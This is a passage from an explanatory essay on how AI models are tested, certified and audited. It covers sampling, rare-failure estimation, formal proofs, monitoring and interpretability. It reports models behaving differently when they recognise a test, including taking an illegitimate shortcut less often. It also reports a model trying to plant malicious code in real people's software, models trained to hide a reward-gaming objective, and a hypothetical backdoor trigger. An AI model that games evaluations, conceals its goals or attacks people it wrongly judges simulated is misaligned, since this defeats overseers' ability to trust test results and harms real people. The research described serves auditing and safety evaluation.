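3. Describe how the classes depend on one another. For example, lightning is more likely in a storm.
4. Let software calculate a probability for every combination.
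5. Draw combinations at random and find or simulate a test case for each.

Dependencies between conditions affect how often each combination should appear in a test. Suppose 10% of the hospital's photographs come from phones, and 40% of those are badly lit, compared with 5% of clinic photographs. Badly lit phone photographs then make up 4% of the total. A tester who treated camera and lighting as independent would expect only 0.85%, and would include about a fifth as many of these photographs as needed, even though they may be the hardest cases.

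In principle, the tester should keep dividing the classes until the model is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible systematically. One reason is that a model can fail on unlabelled groups, as a melanoma model can. But an approximate description of the classes is better than none, and it gives the buyer and vendor something specific to disagree about before the test.

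A written description also lets a tester reuse old results by giving each class its new weight, so the hospital can get from 4.7% to 11.5% without another test. But the new figure is less certain. In a test on 311 melanomas, about 31 would be phone photographs. If half of future melanomas come from phones, the estimate depends heavily on those 31, and its 95% margin of error grows from about 2 percentage points to about 7.

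### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some conditions are so rare that a random sample contains few of them. Suppose thick fog affects one aircraft approach in 1,000, and engineers want to know how often a camera system misses a sign in fog. They would need about a million random approaches to get 1,000 in fog. It is much cheaper to test 1,000 foggy approaches on purpose and then weight the result. If the system misses the sign in 50 of them, fog accounts for

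0.001 × 5% = 0.005%

or five missed signs per 100,000 approaches. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It works only if the engineers know how common fog is. If fog actually affects three approaches in 1,000, the true figure is three times as high.

Another method is to extrapolate from near-misses. Suppose that in every million miles, a fleet of cars brakes harder than 4 m/s² 1,000 times, harder than 5 m/s² 100 times, and harder than 6 m/s² ten times. If each further step also makes such braking ten times rarer, the cars will need more than 9 m/s², roughly the limit of tyres on a dry road, once in 100 million miles. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of rare floods, gives reasons to expect such regular patterns. But small errors compound with each step. If each step beyond 6 m/s² made the braking only eight times rarer, the cars would need more than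 9 m/s² about twice as often as predicted.

A larger problem is that some failures have no near-misses. A car that doesn't detect a pedestrian doesn't brake, so the hard-braking record won't show the problem before the car hits someone. Extrapolating from near-misses covers only crashes that develop the same way.

### Bounds that allow for change

A distributionally robust bound limits how bad performance can get if the inputs change by no more than a stated amount. In one simple version, P is the tested population and Q is any future population in which no kind of input is more than k times as common as in P. Then

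miss rate under Q ≤ k × miss rate under P

If phone photographs go from 10% of the melanomas to 50%, they become five times as common, so k = 5 and the bound is 5 × 4.7% = 23.5%. The actual rate is 11.5%. The bound is higher because it has to hold even if the hardest photographs of every kind become five times as common.

The hospital could use this to build a safety margin into the contract. For a 5% limit to hold under any fivefold change, the model must miss at most 1% of melanomas in the test. Proving this requires testing the model on 299 melanomas without a miss, instead of 59. The guarantee is rigorous and doesn't require predicting which photographs will become more common. However, someone must choose k, and a vendor will prefer a small value.

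The bound doesn't cover kinds of input that were absent from the test, because it assumes that each kind is at most a fixed number of times as common in use as in the test. If the test contained no phone photographs, a single one in use violates that assumption. Other robust bounds allow for inputs that differ slightly from the tested ones, but they need a limit on how quickly the model's errors can increase as an input changes. For a large neural network, that limit is usually unknown or too loose to be useful.

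### What proof can cover

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including those nobody has tried. Levy and Perl describe the best-known example, in which Guy Katz and colleagues verified a network for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. One property they verified was that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

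The proof uses the fact that each neuron in such a network either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. For any given combination of zero and positive neurons, the network reduces to linear equations, and a solver can check whether any input in the range leads to forbidden advice. If none does under any combination, the property holds throughout the range. A network of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The solver can rule out most of them without checking them one by one, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow.

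Levy and Perl put the practical limit on network size at a few thousand neurons. An exact method for counting a network's errors took hours on networks of 300 neurons and failed to finish within 24 hours on slightly larger ones. Newer tools can handle some much larger image networks, but mostly for narrow properties, such as whether the answer stays the same after a tiny change in the brightness of one picture.

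The other difficulty is stating what to prove, and faster computers would not remove it. The inputs to the collision-avoidance network are distances, angles and speeds, so "close and approaching from the left" is easy to write as a set of inequalities. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a melanoma, which is why the hospital needs a neural network.

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that world model. The proof could concern a patient's health or a city's power supply, not only a neural network's output.

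The world model plays the same role as the domain assumptions in Zave and Jackson's formula, and the guarantee depends on its accuracy. Suppose a verifier proves that an insulin pump has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing dangerously low blood sugar. The proof depends on equations for how the patient's body responds to food, exercise and insulin. If there is a 2% chance that the equations omit something important, such as the effect of an illness, the overall risk could be as high as about 2%. The model can allow for a range of patients, but someone still has to check that the range includes the patients who will use the pump.

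Proof is therefore most promising where people understand the surroundings well, as with aircraft in flight. It needs the network's weights, so a black-box tester can't do it, but nobody has to understand what the neurons represent.

### Models that recognise a test

A test also differs from ordinary use in that the model may recognise it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and evaluation invariance as the extent to which its behaviour stays the same whether or not it is being tested. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, ordinary use is a condition that was not tested. Volkswagen's engine software created the same problem by simpler means. Evaluation awareness, like pleasing the grader, is a concern for language models and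 agents, not for the melanoma model.

OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder. But a model may suspect a test without acting on it. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice, and cheema reports that it found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the behaviour changed. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the test results.

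*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect more directly in a small experiment. The task offered an agent a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. peralice calls the finding very tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one environment.

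A contract could include a paired test of this kind and limit the difference between the two rates. A small difference would not be reassuring if the model treated both versions as possible tests, because it could then behave better in both than it does in ordinary use.

Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. During a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of the situation, in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other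 companies, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects a test.

### Monitoring, fallback and renewed certification

Levy and Perl treat a certificate as valid only within the tested range. They propose a monitor that detects when conditions leave that range and switches to a fallback, such as bringing a car safely to a stop. For the hospital, the fallback could be a dermatologist.

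Suppose phones supply half of all photographs and half of the melanomas. A filter sends 90% of phone photographs straight to a dermatologist, along with 5% of clinic photographs by mistake. Of every 100 melanomas, the model then assesses 5 from phones and 47.5 from the clinic. It misses about 2.4 of these 52.5, or 4.6%, so it meets the limit again. But dermatologists must now examine almost half of all the photographs, which removes much of the saving that justified buying the model.

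This filter works because someone already knows that phones are a problem. A filter for unusual photographs might catch those from an unfamiliar camera, but it will probably miss a change that leaves the photographs looking normal, such as a new group of patients whose melanomas have little pigment.

Monitoring can catch some changes early if it covers inputs as well as errors. Missed melanomas may take a year or more to be discovered, but a hospital can count phone photographs every day. It could investigate when their share reached 10%, before they pushed the miss rate over the limit. The hospital would still have to compare the model's answers with later diagnoses to notice changes it did not expect.

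Monitoring an AI agent typically means having another model review its actions and written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. Monitoring provides evidence from real use, which matters more when models recognise that they are being tested, but it depends on the agent leaving signs that the monitor can read. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

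Levy and Perl would renew the certificate after an update or a change in operating conditions. But because of underspecification, an updated model can match the old score and still behave differently in conditions the test didn't cover. The hospital should therefore also repeat the stress tests, including the one for phone photographs. The contract should list the events that trigger a new test, such as a new camera or a retrained model.

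Someone then has to act on the result. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model, and 95 were using the second.

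## What can inspecting a model reveal that testing misses?

Outside tests were enough to show that Epic's sepsis model worked badly. But even a large test on the right patients can miss a fault if the test data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. The best-known example is the asthma pattern that Wang and colleagues cite against predictive optimisation, and people discovered it by inspecting a model.

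### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, they rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient.

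The team was also training a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's chance of dying, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care.

Testing on held-out data would not expose this fault. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care, but 25% would die if they stayed at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death is correct for the held-out patients, because they had intensive care too. Removing the asthma rule would lower the model's test score. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would send asthma patients home, and five times as many of them would die.

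The contract would have needed a different task, because the project measured deaths among patients after hospitals had treated them, while the decision depended on what would happen to patients without that treatment. To measure this directly, a hospital would have to send some asthma patients home at random, and Caruana (2017) notes that collecting such data would be unethical.

A clause that required no new outcomes would have caught the problem. A tester could take existing records, change the asthma entry from "no" to "yes", and check that the predicted risk never falls. This test needs only black-box access, and doctors could have written similar clauses for other serious illnesses. But nobody had thought of an asthma clause before the rule appeared. The method suits tables better than photographs, which have no separate entries to change.

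The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. It knew several ways to correct that, such as retraining them without asthma patients, but worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression for the trial because anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

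Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. It calculates risk by adding up separate terms:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₅₆(respiration rate, blood urea)

Each of the 56 terms is a curve for one feature or a heat map for a pair, so a doctor can inspect and redraw it. The model ranked patients correctly 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% for random forests, which are much harder to read. The model had also learned the asthma pattern, and it gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either of these last two patterns.

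A readable model is harder to inspect when the problem is larger. A second model, for predicting hospital readmissions, had 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues examined only the most important terms for three patients.

### Finding faults and proving performance

The pneumonia project illustrates the advantages that Shen grants to interpretability. The doctors rejected the asthma rule without collecting any new records, so inspection can need much less data than testing. Inspection also exposed the problem even though the requirements did not mention asthma, and it identified the patients for whom the model would fail.

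Shen asks why anyone would want a model that people can work through by hand when a computer can run it faster and more precisely. People can consider vague goals and imaginary cases as they read. A doctor who sees the asthma rule immediately pictures a patient at home who can't breathe. It is harder to keep cases realistic when a program searches for inputs that break the model.

But inspection seldom proves that a model will perform well. Even if doctors repaired the three suspicious terms in the pneumonia model and found the other 53 sensible, they would still need test data to estimate how many deaths it would fail to predict. Shen also argues that a buyer should settle the contract's requirements first rather than derive them from a finished model. That is good advice, but the pneumonia team started with a clear goal and still left out something important.

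### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need to see more than inputs and outputs. They distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can submit inputs and see outputs | Test sets and attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output | Attacks guided by that information |
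| White-box | The whole model, including its weights, and the ability to retrain it | Faster attacks, interpretability tools, and retraining to bring out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Tracing faults to their source and choosing better tests |

They object to black-box audits mainly because a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. Suppose someone tampered with the melanoma model's training data to make it answer "benign" whenever a small blue square appears in a corner of the photograph. A test on photographs of 311 ordinary melanomas would almost certainly not include that square.

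White-box access makes the search for such failures more efficient. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the output, then adjust the photograph to make the model fail. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, so an auditor without the weights who estimated these effects by changing one value at a time would need about 150,000 runs. With the weights, software can calculate all the effects in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

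Casper and colleagues also describe how interpretability could provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a language model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it does not. If the auditor also cannot infer a user's politics from the model's internal activity, that is stronger evidence, but not proof, because a better method might still find the information.

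Auditors can get much of the benefit of white-box access without understanding how the model works. For example, they can use its weights to design attacks, or retrain it to reveal abilities that its developer suppressed but did not remove. Casper and colleagues therefore make a better case against relying on black-box tests than for requiring interpretability. They acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

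*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Such access lets auditors see how the actual system behaves, works for any system design, and exposes less of the developer's intellectual property. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, so the two positions are compatible.

Developers fear that auditors with more access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tools remotely without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the company, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants. A hospital could then have an independent laboratory examine the melanoma model without either of them receiving a copy.

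### A search for a hidden objective

Anthropic ran an auditing exercise in which researchers knew what an audit should find because they had planted it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to please reward models, the programs that score answers during training in place of human judges.

They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws. The model also began to exploit the other five, so it had learned a general objective and not only a list of habits. They also trained it to conceal this objective when people asked about it.

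Four teams that knew none of this then investigated the model. Some could use sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to ideas people recognise.

| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 31 |
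| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | Black-box access only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The hours for the successful teams measure the time each took to discover that the model knew about the invented flaws. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviour and looked at which features became active. One of these features led the team to the invented documents. Team 3 had the weights but ran the model only as a black box. The team wrote the opening words of the model's replies, as if the model were making private notes, and the continuations mentioned reward models. It also found the documents by searching the training data.

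Team 4 noticed some odd behaviour but identified fewer than 15% of the habits and never found their cause. Once the other teams knew the cause, they could search the data for the remaining flaws or ask the model to list them. Knowing the cause let them predict behaviour they had not tested, which is especially useful when a model can recognise a test.

The exercise is stronger evidence for the value of access to training data than for the value of interpretability. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search tool, which compares the meanings of texts, could have replaced team 1's method. When they searched for team 1's sentence, one of the invented documents ranked 20th among 4.5 million texts. Sparse autoencoders had an advantage in some cases where this search failed, such as when starting from a conversation in which the model simply added chocolate to a recipe.

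Four teams are too few to rank the methods, and the teams differed in size. Team 4 lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed more. Marks and colleagues also believe Team 4 could have succeeded in principle.

A larger comparison is less favourable to interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, and had an AI agent audit them with different tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to write varied prompts. The agent also found behaviours more easily when models had learned them from invented documents than from demonstrations. The model in the earlier exercise had learned about the flaws from such documents, which may have made it easier to audit than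 a model that picked up a bad objective in ordinary training.

Outside such exercises, nobody has a full list of a model's problems to check an audit against. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* identifies this as a major challenge, because auditors who find three problems in a real model can't tell whether there is a fourth.

### Explaining only what the regulator distrusts

A regulator may not need to understand a whole model if it knows what it is worried about. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a lender that wants accurate predictions and a regulator that also wants similar approval rates for minority and other applicants. The regulator can see only a simple summary of the lender's complex model, which comes from fitting a linear formula to its scores:

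score ≈ β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄ + β₅x₅

Each x is a fact from the applicant's credit file, and each β measures how strongly the score changes with it. The regulator sets the required β values, and the lender can use any model whose summary matches them.

A general explanation uses the five facts that best summarise the predictions overall, while a targeted explanation uses the five that best predict whether an applicant belongs to a minority. Those facts are the most likely source of the gap.

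Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables. They trained models on 80% of the files and measured the results on the rest, approving everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying:

| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| Any model | 4.5 percentage points |
| Any model that matches a general explanation | 0.9 points |
| Any model that matches a targeted explanation | About zero |

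Restricting the lender to a fully transparent formula with five variables reduced the disparity by only about one percentage point and made the predictions considerably worse. Requiring the whole model to be simple was therefore worse for both the lender and the regulator.

The results come from a simulation in which the researchers played both parts and had to infer race and ethnicity from names and addresses. A regulator with the same information could also limit the gap in approval rates directly, without any explanation of the model. The targeted explanation is also close to a performance contract, because a tester can calculate the β's by running the model on a set of credit files, and the lender passes if they match.

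Explanations have a clearer advantage when the regulator cares about conditions that it can't observe yet. In a second simulation, the regulator wanted credit scores to remain accurate in a recession. Constraining the explanation again improved the results from the regulator's point of view, but made the scores less accurate in good times. Blattner and colleagues had to assume which borrowers would default in a recession, however, and a real regulator would have to make a similar guess.

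They also prove that a simple model is the better choice when the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe than the difference between that model and the lender's. A targeted explanation works well if the two sides disagree about only a few variables, but if they disagree about almost everything, the regulator may do better to insist on a model it can read in full.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

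Interpretability could also help a developer prove that a model meets a performance contract. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tests this on small networks that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. A developer can prove such a network's accuracy by trying all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, but this quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

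The researchers worked out that each network gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore skip most combinations and check a much smaller set of worst cases, with at most three different numbers in each.

A proof has to hold even where the explanation is incomplete, so it assumes that every unexplained part of the network does as much damage as possible. The shorter proofs rely more on the explanation and guarantee less. These are averages over 151 networks:

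| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into parts | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use a fuller account of how the parts work | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The method can also be used to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that it rewards both accuracy and simplicity, since a faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simple one gives a shorter proof. An explanation that merely sounds convincing would not tighten the guarantee or shorten the proof.

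Ordinary testing is still hard to improve on when the target is average accuracy. If a network answered all 299 inputs in a random sample correctly, a tester could be 95% confident that its accuracy was above 99%, which is higher than either of the shorter proofs guarantees. The proofs offer certainty instead of 95% confidence. Certainty would be most valuable for limits such as one failure in a billion, where sampling is impractical, but a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy is far from such a limit.

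Large models are harder because small unexplained errors accumulate. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error after each layer of a network using

εₗ ≤ K × εₗ₋₁ + δ

where εₗ₋₁ is the largest possible error from the layer before, K is the most by which the layer can magnify it, and δ is the new error that the layer adds. If K is 2, the bound after 20 layers is about a million times δ. The real error may be tiny, but the proof has to allow for the worst case.

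The same paper shows how software could in principle construct these proofs from features it finds automatically, so researchers would not have to write one by hand for each model. In practice, the errors are still too large for the method to guarantee anything useful about a large model as a whole.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that search for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour, and prove that it agrees with the full network over a continuous range of inputs. At least within that range, this addresses the worry that the circuit, as an explanation, may not match what the model computed.

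### Interpretability in late 2026

Researchers may still need several methods to read a whole network, even if single neurons are as readable as the late-2026 studies by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap suggest. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, expects different tools to suit different parts of a network, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

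Others doubt that this work will lead to a full explanation. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that years of research have produced little practical insight, and that a large model may be too complex to explain in terms a person could hold in mind. They would rather study broad patterns in a model's behaviour and internal activity than work upwards from its smallest parts.

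Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues more narrowly in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that developers should use both interpretability and black-box testing, because one may catch what the other misses. He doubts that either can reliably rule out deception by an advanced model. The AuditBench results fit this view, since interpretability tools sometimes helped but were not the best tools.

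The findings about neurons came after both essays and answer part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection, but they do not show that anyone can combine the parts into a short account of the whole model.
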